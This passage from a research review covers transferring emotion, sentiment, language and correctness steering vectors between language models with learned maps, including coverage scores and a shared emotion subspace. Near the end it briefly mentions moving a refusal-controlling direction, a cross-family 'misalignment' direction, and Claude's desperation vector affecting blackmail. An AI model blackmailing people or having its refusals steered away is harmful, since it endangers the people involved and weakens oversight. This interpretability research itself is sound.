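With only 100 pictures, the average cosines were 0.14 for ImageNet and 0.38 for neutral faces. After centering, 100 pictures vary along at most 99 of the 4,096 dimensions, so they don't determine how the rotation should map the other dimensions. Even 3,000 pictures leave at least 1,097 dimensions undetermined, so a larger set might raise the cosines further.

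The kind of picture used to compute the rotation also matters. For emotion vectors made from faces, neutral faces work better than ImageNet pictures, probably in part because they came from AffectNet, the same collection as the emotional faces. For emotion vectors made from Qwen3-Max's stories, ImageNet pictures work better, giving a cosine of 0.29 compared with 0.21 for neutral faces.

A map fitted on pictures can work poorly on text. InternVL3.5's and Qwen3-VL's vectors from these stories have a cosine of 0.93 with no map, presumably because of the models' shared lineage. The neutral-face rotation lowers this to 0.27, and the ImageNet rotation to 0.35. Since the vectors were already closely aligned, the loss comes from the map. The low cosines for Ministral-3's story vectors are therefore weak evidence that it represents emotional text differently from Qwen3-VL.

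### How high the held-out test can score

Scores on the held-out emotion test averaged only 0.31 between Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL. Even this average may be too high, because subtracting the mean over all six emotions can reveal the one left out.

Xing and colleagues largely remove this problem with a step described in the appendix. Before each fit, they center the five remaining vectors again, so that only the differences among them affect the rotation. If six vectors add up to zero, the mean of any five is minus one fifth of the sixth, so subtracting that mean removes the component that would have revealed the sixth vector.

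It also makes a high score impossible for many sets of emotions. If a model places joy, fear and sadness at evenly spaced points on a circle, fear is at right angles to the line from joy to sadness. A centered fit on joy and sadness determines what that line maps to in the other model, but not what fear maps to. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two models with identical arrangements but unrelated axes would score about zero on fear.

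We can estimate the highest possible score for six emotions. Assume that both models arrange them identically, that the vectors have equal lengths and add up to zero, and that the axes are unrelated. The average held-out cosine can then be at most

$$1 - \frac{25}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} 1/p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of variance that the $k$-th principal component of the six vectors explains. If all five components explain 20%, the maximum is zero. The table applies the formula to the shares reported for Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, using the geometric mean of the two results.

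| Source of the vectors | Approximate maximum | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Stories by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Stories by Qwen3-Max | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Stories by Qwen3-VL | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| AffectNet faces | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| RAF-DB faces | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Synthetic portraits | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Synthetic scenes | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The average maximum is about 0.35, so a measured average of 0.31 is close to the best possible for two models with these proportions. The score of 0.13 for Gemini's stories reflects how evenly those six vectors are spread, so it isn't necessarily the weakest result. Scores for single emotions need the same caution. With RAF-DB faces, the held-out cosine was 0.01 for sadness and 0.00 for surprise, which doesn't show that the models represent either emotion differently.

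Xing and colleagues used a permutation control to account for any remaining advantage from centering. They shuffled the emotion labels of one model 500 times and repeated all six fits after each shuffle, so the shuffled data had the same advantage as the real data. For every source, the real score was between 2.6 and 3.7 standard deviations above the shuffled average.

Fitting a rotation on pictures and then adjusting it on five emotions raised the held-out cosine for AffectNet vectors from 0.47 to 0.58 when the pictures came from ImageNet, and from 0.70 to 0.76 when they were neutral faces. The adjustment changes the rotation as little as possible, so it keeps the original wherever the five emotions provide no information. Starting from a random rotation gave a cosine of 0.32, about the same as fitting on the five emotions alone.

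### Steering with a moved vector

To test whether the moved vectors still work, Xing and colleagues added them to a model's activations at the image positions. They asked the model how the person in the picture felt, began its answer with "They feel", and measured the probability of each emotion word. The pictures were AffectNet faces that the model had classified correctly without steering. The table shows the average rise in the log-probability of the added emotion at a strength of 0.5.

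| From | To | No map | ImageNet map | Neutral-face map | Target's own vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 | Qwen3-VL | 0.04 | 3.33 | 4.11 | 4.96 |
| Qwen3-VL | Ministral-3 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Ministral-3 | InternVL3.5 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.52 | 2.19 |
| InternVL3.5 | Ministral-3 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.29 |
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | 4.83 | 3.89 | 4.46 | 4.96 |
| Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | 2.11 | 1.58 | 1.98 | 2.19 |

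In the first four rows, the models have unrelated axes, and vectors moved without a map had almost no effect. The ImageNet map restored 52% to 67% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and the neutral-face map restored 69% to 89%. On average, the moved vectors also made the other five emotions less likely, and reversing their sign reversed both effects. Randomly rotated vectors had almost no effect.

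In the last two rows, where the models share a lineage, the unmapped vectors work about as well as the target's own. Both maps weaken them. The neutral-face map does so even though it raises their cosine similarity with the target's vectors from 0.71 to 0.83, so a higher cosine doesn't guarantee a stronger effect.

Emotion vectors computed from text also steered how a model read faces after they were transferred with a map fitted on pictures. Ministral-3's vectors, computed from Qwen3-Max's stories, raised the log-probability in Qwen3-VL by 3.01 when transferred with the ImageNet map, even though their cosine with Qwen3-VL's own story vectors was only 0.29. The AffectNet vectors had a higher cosine with their counterparts, 0.47, but their effect was only slightly larger, at 3.33.

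A rise of 3.33 in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 28, but the model had recognized a different emotion, so the starting probability is usually tiny and the answer often stays the same. When Xing and colleagues steered Qwen3-VL with its own disgust vector, its answer changed to disgust for only 32 of 3,500 AffectNet images. The other five vectors changed the answer to their target emotion for 14% to 60% of images. The cross-model tests measured only log-probabilities, so we don't know how often a vector moved from another model changes the answer.

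The effects in different target models aren't directly comparable either. Xing and colleagues tested the moved vectors at only one layer per model, about two-thirds of the way through. In a separate test on RAF-DB faces, Ministral-3's own vectors raised the log-probability by 1.25 at that layer but by 2.40 nine layers earlier. A moved vector's effect is therefore more informative as a share of the effect of the target model's own vectors than as a raw number.

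### A consensus of three models, tested on a fourth

If each model's emotion vectors combine a part common to all the models with a part specific to that model, averaging across models should keep the common part. Xing and colleagues rotated the activations of Ministral-3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 into a shared coordinate frame, then averaged each emotion's vectors over the three models and seven sources. This produced six consensus vectors, one per emotion, whose differences span at most five dimensions.

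This small subspace contains a substantial part of the original vectors. The average cosine between an original vector and its projection onto the subspace ranged from 0.57 to 0.64, depending on the model and the map. A random five-dimensional subspace would give about 0.03. Each model's own vectors contributed to the average, which raises these cosines somewhat.

A cosine of 0.6 means only 36% of a vector's squared length lies in the shared subspace, but that part seems to produce most of the steering effect. Xing and colleagues split Qwen3-VL's vectors into the shared part and the remainder, and gave both the same length. The shared part raised the matching emotion slightly more than the whole vector did, while the remainder had very little effect. This may explain why two vectors with a fairly low cosine can have similar effects on behavior, since much of the difference between them could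 lie in parts that hardly influence the answer.

Xing and colleagues also report that, after alignment, differences between models account for only 0.4% of the variance among the emotion vectors, compared with 33% for emotion. The 0.4% isn't good evidence that the models are similar, because it measures only shifts that affect all six emotions alike, and subtracting the mean over the emotions had already removed nearly all of those. Differences in how two models represent fear or disgust fall into the remaining 67%, along with differences between the sources.

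Two of the three models share a Qwen lineage, so the consensus is weighted toward that family. The test on Google's Gemma-3 is more independent. Xing and colleagues moved the consensus vectors into its 12B and 27B versions, which have widths of 3,840 and 5,376, compared with 4,096 for the original three models. Gemma-3 contributed no emotion vectors to the consensus and only processed the neutral faces or ImageNet pictures needed to fit a map.

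In both versions, the consensus vectors resembled Gemma-3's own emotion vectors and steered its descriptions of faces toward the intended emotion. Models therefore don't need equal widths and depths for this kind of transfer. The test used a steering strength of 0.1, a fifth of the usual strength, so its effect sizes aren't comparable with those in the earlier table.

### A sentiment probe in 110 pairs of models

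In a much larger study, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) moved a direction for sentiment, which is close to valence, between language models. They tested all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters.

Each source model's probe is the difference between its average activation for 50 positive film reviews and its average for 50 negative ones. The classification of a new review depends on which side of the midpoint between the two averages its activation falls, measured along the probe.

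To move the probe, Armstrong and colleagues ran the same unlabeled texts through both models and fitted a linear map from the source's activations to the target's. They used ridge regression, which penalizes large entries in the map's matrix. They then passed the source activations for the 100 labeled reviews through the map, rebuilt the probe from the results, and tested it on the target's activations for 500 other reviews. The table shows the average accuracy over all pairs. The coverage scores measure how well the fitting texts suit the probe, as the next subsection explains.

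| Texts used to fit the map | Accuracy in the target | Average coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 arithmetic problems | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| 5,400 questions from nine fields | 81.7% | 0.63 |
| The same questions and 10 film reviews | 85.4% | 0.67 |
| The same questions and 256 reviews from Yelp | 88.6% | 0.87 |
| The same questions and 256 film reviews | 89.6% | 0.90 |
| None: the target's own probe | 89.5% | |

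Guessing would give 50%, and a map fitted on arithmetic problems does barely better, although the models and probes are the same in every row. Fitting the map on general questions gives most of the possible accuracy, and adding a few hundred unlabeled reviews gives the rest. Business reviews from Yelp work almost as well as film reviews, so the reviews don't have to come from the same collection. A nonlinear map fitted on the general questions reached only 80.1%, so a more flexible map didn't make up for the missing reviews.

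Moving a probe works better than building a new one only when labels are scarce. With 10 unlabeled reviews added to the general questions, the moved probe was about 9 percentage points more accurate than one built in the target from 10 labeled reviews. With 50 reviews, the two were equally accurate. Labels for emotion vectors are usually easy to get, because researchers can run the same finished stories through the target, so moving an emotion vector is mainly a test of how the two models correspond.

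Family and size had little effect when the texts used for fitting suited the direction. Armstrong and colleagues show this for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a direction moved within a family recovered 99% of the improvement that the target's own direction gave, and one moved across families recovered 98%. On ARC, a set of science questions, the figures were 85% and 88%, although larger source models did better. Armstrong and colleagues also moved a direction that controls whether a model declines a request. It could steer the target's behavior, and family and size again made little difference. They don't break down the sentiment results by family or size.

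Whether two models belong to the same family may matter more when the fitting texts are less suitable. When only the general questions were used for fitting, the ARC direction recovered 45% of the improvement between models in the same family and 11% between models from different families, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. For sentiment, moving a probe from instruction-tuned models to base models recovered 66% of the accuracy above chance on average, and moving it to the same model's base version recovered 107%. With unlabeled reviews added to the fitting texts, the figures were 93% and 97%. The comparison includes only four base models and one random seed, but it is consistent with the results for InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL.

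The design of the sentiment test favors transfer. Each review ended with the prompt "Sentiment:", and Armstrong and colleagues recorded the activation at the end of that prompt, in a layer three-quarters of the way through the network. The model is about to name the sentiment there, so the activation may partly represent its answer. There is also more theoretical reason to expect a linear relation between models near the output than in the middle layers. The direction for an emotion that a story conveys without naming could be harder to transfer.

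### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results with a score for how well the fitting texts cover a direction. Write the direction as a combination of the principal components of the source model's activations on those texts, with weights $a_i$. Let $s_i$ be the sum of the squared activations along component $i$, after centering. It equals the variance along that component times the number of texts. With a penalty of $\lambda$, ridge regression keeps only the fraction $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$ of each part of the direction. The coverage score is the length of what remains, divided by the original length:

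$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i a_i^2\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}}$$

Suppose that the fitting texts vary a lot in valence ($s_1 = 9$) but hardly at all in arousal ($s_2 = 0.1$), and that the penalty is 1. We want to move a direction made equally of both. The map keeps $9/10 = 0.90$ of the valence part but only $0.1/1.1 = 0.09$ of the arousal part, so the score is

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{0.90^2 + 0.09^2}{2}} = 0.64.$$

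Even if the two models are otherwise identical, the moved direction is now 39 degrees away from the correct one and consists almost entirely of valence. A direction that should distinguish terror from misery would respond mainly to whether a text is pleasant. Adding texts that vary in arousal until $s_2$ is also 9 raises the score to 0.90. The moved direction then points exactly the right way but is 10% too short, which rescaling corrects.

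Armstrong and colleagues prove a bound on the error. If the two models' activations are linearly related on the texts in question, apart from random noise, the angle $\theta$ between the expected moved direction and the expected native one satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1, and it is large when the true relation between the models shrinks this direction much more than others. At a coverage of 0.90, the bound is informative only if $\kappa$ is below about 2.3. The proof also does not account for the step that rescales the mapped activations to length one.

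Assuming a linear relation between the two models' activations seems reasonable for texts like those used to fit the map. On such texts, a linear map explained 47% of the variance in the target model's activations halfway through the network, and a nonlinear map explained about 5 percentage points more. A map fitted on a single field, such as arithmetic or law, did well on that field, but on most other fields its predictions were worse than using the field's average activation.

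Across more than 4,500 runs, coverage had a correlation of 0.45 with the accuracy of the moved sentiment probe and about 0.7 with the recovery of the two correctness directions. These correlations come mostly from differences between maps. When the fitting texts were held constant, coverage barely predicted which pairs of models would have high sentiment accuracy. A researcher can therefore use coverage to check whether the texts are suitable, but not to measure how similar two models are.

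For the second purpose, Armstrong and colleagues replaced the target model's activation at the last token with the mapped activation and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. When they used only the general questions, model pairs with smaller changes recovered more of the correctness directions' effect (correlations of −0.64 for ARC and −0.53 for TruthfulQA). Neither measure requires labels for the target model.

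The texts used to fit a map sometimes need to match the format in which the direction will be used, as well as the subject. The general questions included 600 from ARC, but the map fitted on them recovered only 16% of the improvement on ARC. The direction applies to activations for a question followed by a possible answer, and the map was fitted only on questions. Adding unlabeled answers raised the recovery to 88%. A map for emotion vectors should likewise be fitted on texts in the same format as those the vectors will be applied to, with activations recorded at the same positions.

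The formula doesn't apply directly to Xing and colleagues' rotations, because rotations preserve length. A ridge map removes the part of a direction that the fitting data doesn't cover, whereas a rotation maps it to an arbitrary direction without shrinking it. But insufficient coverage would still explain why more pictures helped and why maps fitted on pictures did badly on vectors from stories.

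### Languages that didn't transfer

Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B belong to the same family and use the same tokenizer, but some directions transferred poorly between them. Chen and colleagues extracted a direction for each of 20 European languages by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on text in that language. Steering with this direction should make the model answer an English prompt in the other language. The table shows how often it did for some of the languages.

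| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |

Greek is the most telling case. Both models have the concept, since each has a direction that makes it answer in Greek more than 80% of the time, but the map fails to transfer it. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages, and found that languages more common in it transferred better. This is what coverage would predict, although nobody has calculated the score for these maps.

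The target model's own vector isn't always a reliable standard. With its own French vector, the 9B model answered in French only 9% of the time, compared with 69% with the vector from the 2B model. The 9B model can clearly answer in French, so the problem must be its own vector or the strength used with it.

Directions for following formatting instructions moved less well than the best language directions. Chen and colleagues extracted the formatting directions at the end of a chat prompt, where special markers separate the user's turn from the model's. They suspect the map handled these positions badly because such markers don't occur in ordinary web text, which would be another failure of coverage. But some instructions also had only about ten examples, so their vectors may have been noisy.

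Other losses may be due to the models. Chen and colleagues compared features that depend on a sentence's structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, with features that depend on its content. They classified a feature as structural if it stayed active when another model changed a sentence's content but kept its form. Between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while content features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Emotion features are presumably content features.

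A linear map from a model of width 768 to one of width 1,024 can reach at most 768 dimensions of the larger model. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific content, which a map from the smaller model couldn't supply.

### Failures that coverage may not explain

A moved direction can change a model's behavior without having any particular meaning. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Syed's *Actionable activation directions for detecting and mitigating emergent misalignment across language model families* (2026) used ridge regression to move a direction for misaligned behavior across four model families. The moved direction changed the target model's behavior, but random directions changed it about as much.

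Poor coverage could have made the moved direction nearly random, but it can't explain why random directions had such a large effect. Perhaps the push was too strong, or the behavior was easy to disturb. In Xing and colleagues' study, random vectors of the same length changed the log-probabilities by at most about 0.3, so the same objection doesn't apply to their emotion vectors.

Small model size may also limit transfer. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal's *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026) found that steering transferred for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and was less effective in smaller ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' own study, two target models with 1.0 and 1.5 billion parameters responded about as strongly to a steering direction moved from another model as to their own. That makes a strict size limit unlikely,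 but they tested only one kind of steering.

Their results for ARC suggest a different reason for failures in small models. In the two smallest source models, the directions had hardly improved the answers or had made them worse. When moved, these directions recovered between −25% and 89% of the improvement, while those from every larger source recovered at least 86%. The larger sources also had better coverage, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Researchers can at least check that an emotion vector works in its original model before trying to move it.

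*Convergence without understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) raises an objection that would hold even if coverage were perfect. As Armstrong and colleagues summarize it, information that several models share can be readable in each of them but have little causal influence on their predictions. A map could then move a sentiment probe exactly, and the probe would classify reviews correctly, while the target model made little use of that direction in its own predictions.

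Armstrong and colleagues never steered with their sentiment probe, so its 89.6% accuracy doesn't show whether the direction affects a model's output. Xing and colleagues' moved vectors changed the target model's predictions, but only for six emotions and in tests on pictures of faces. These studies didn't test whether a moved vector for desperation would affect blackmail, as Claude's own vector does.
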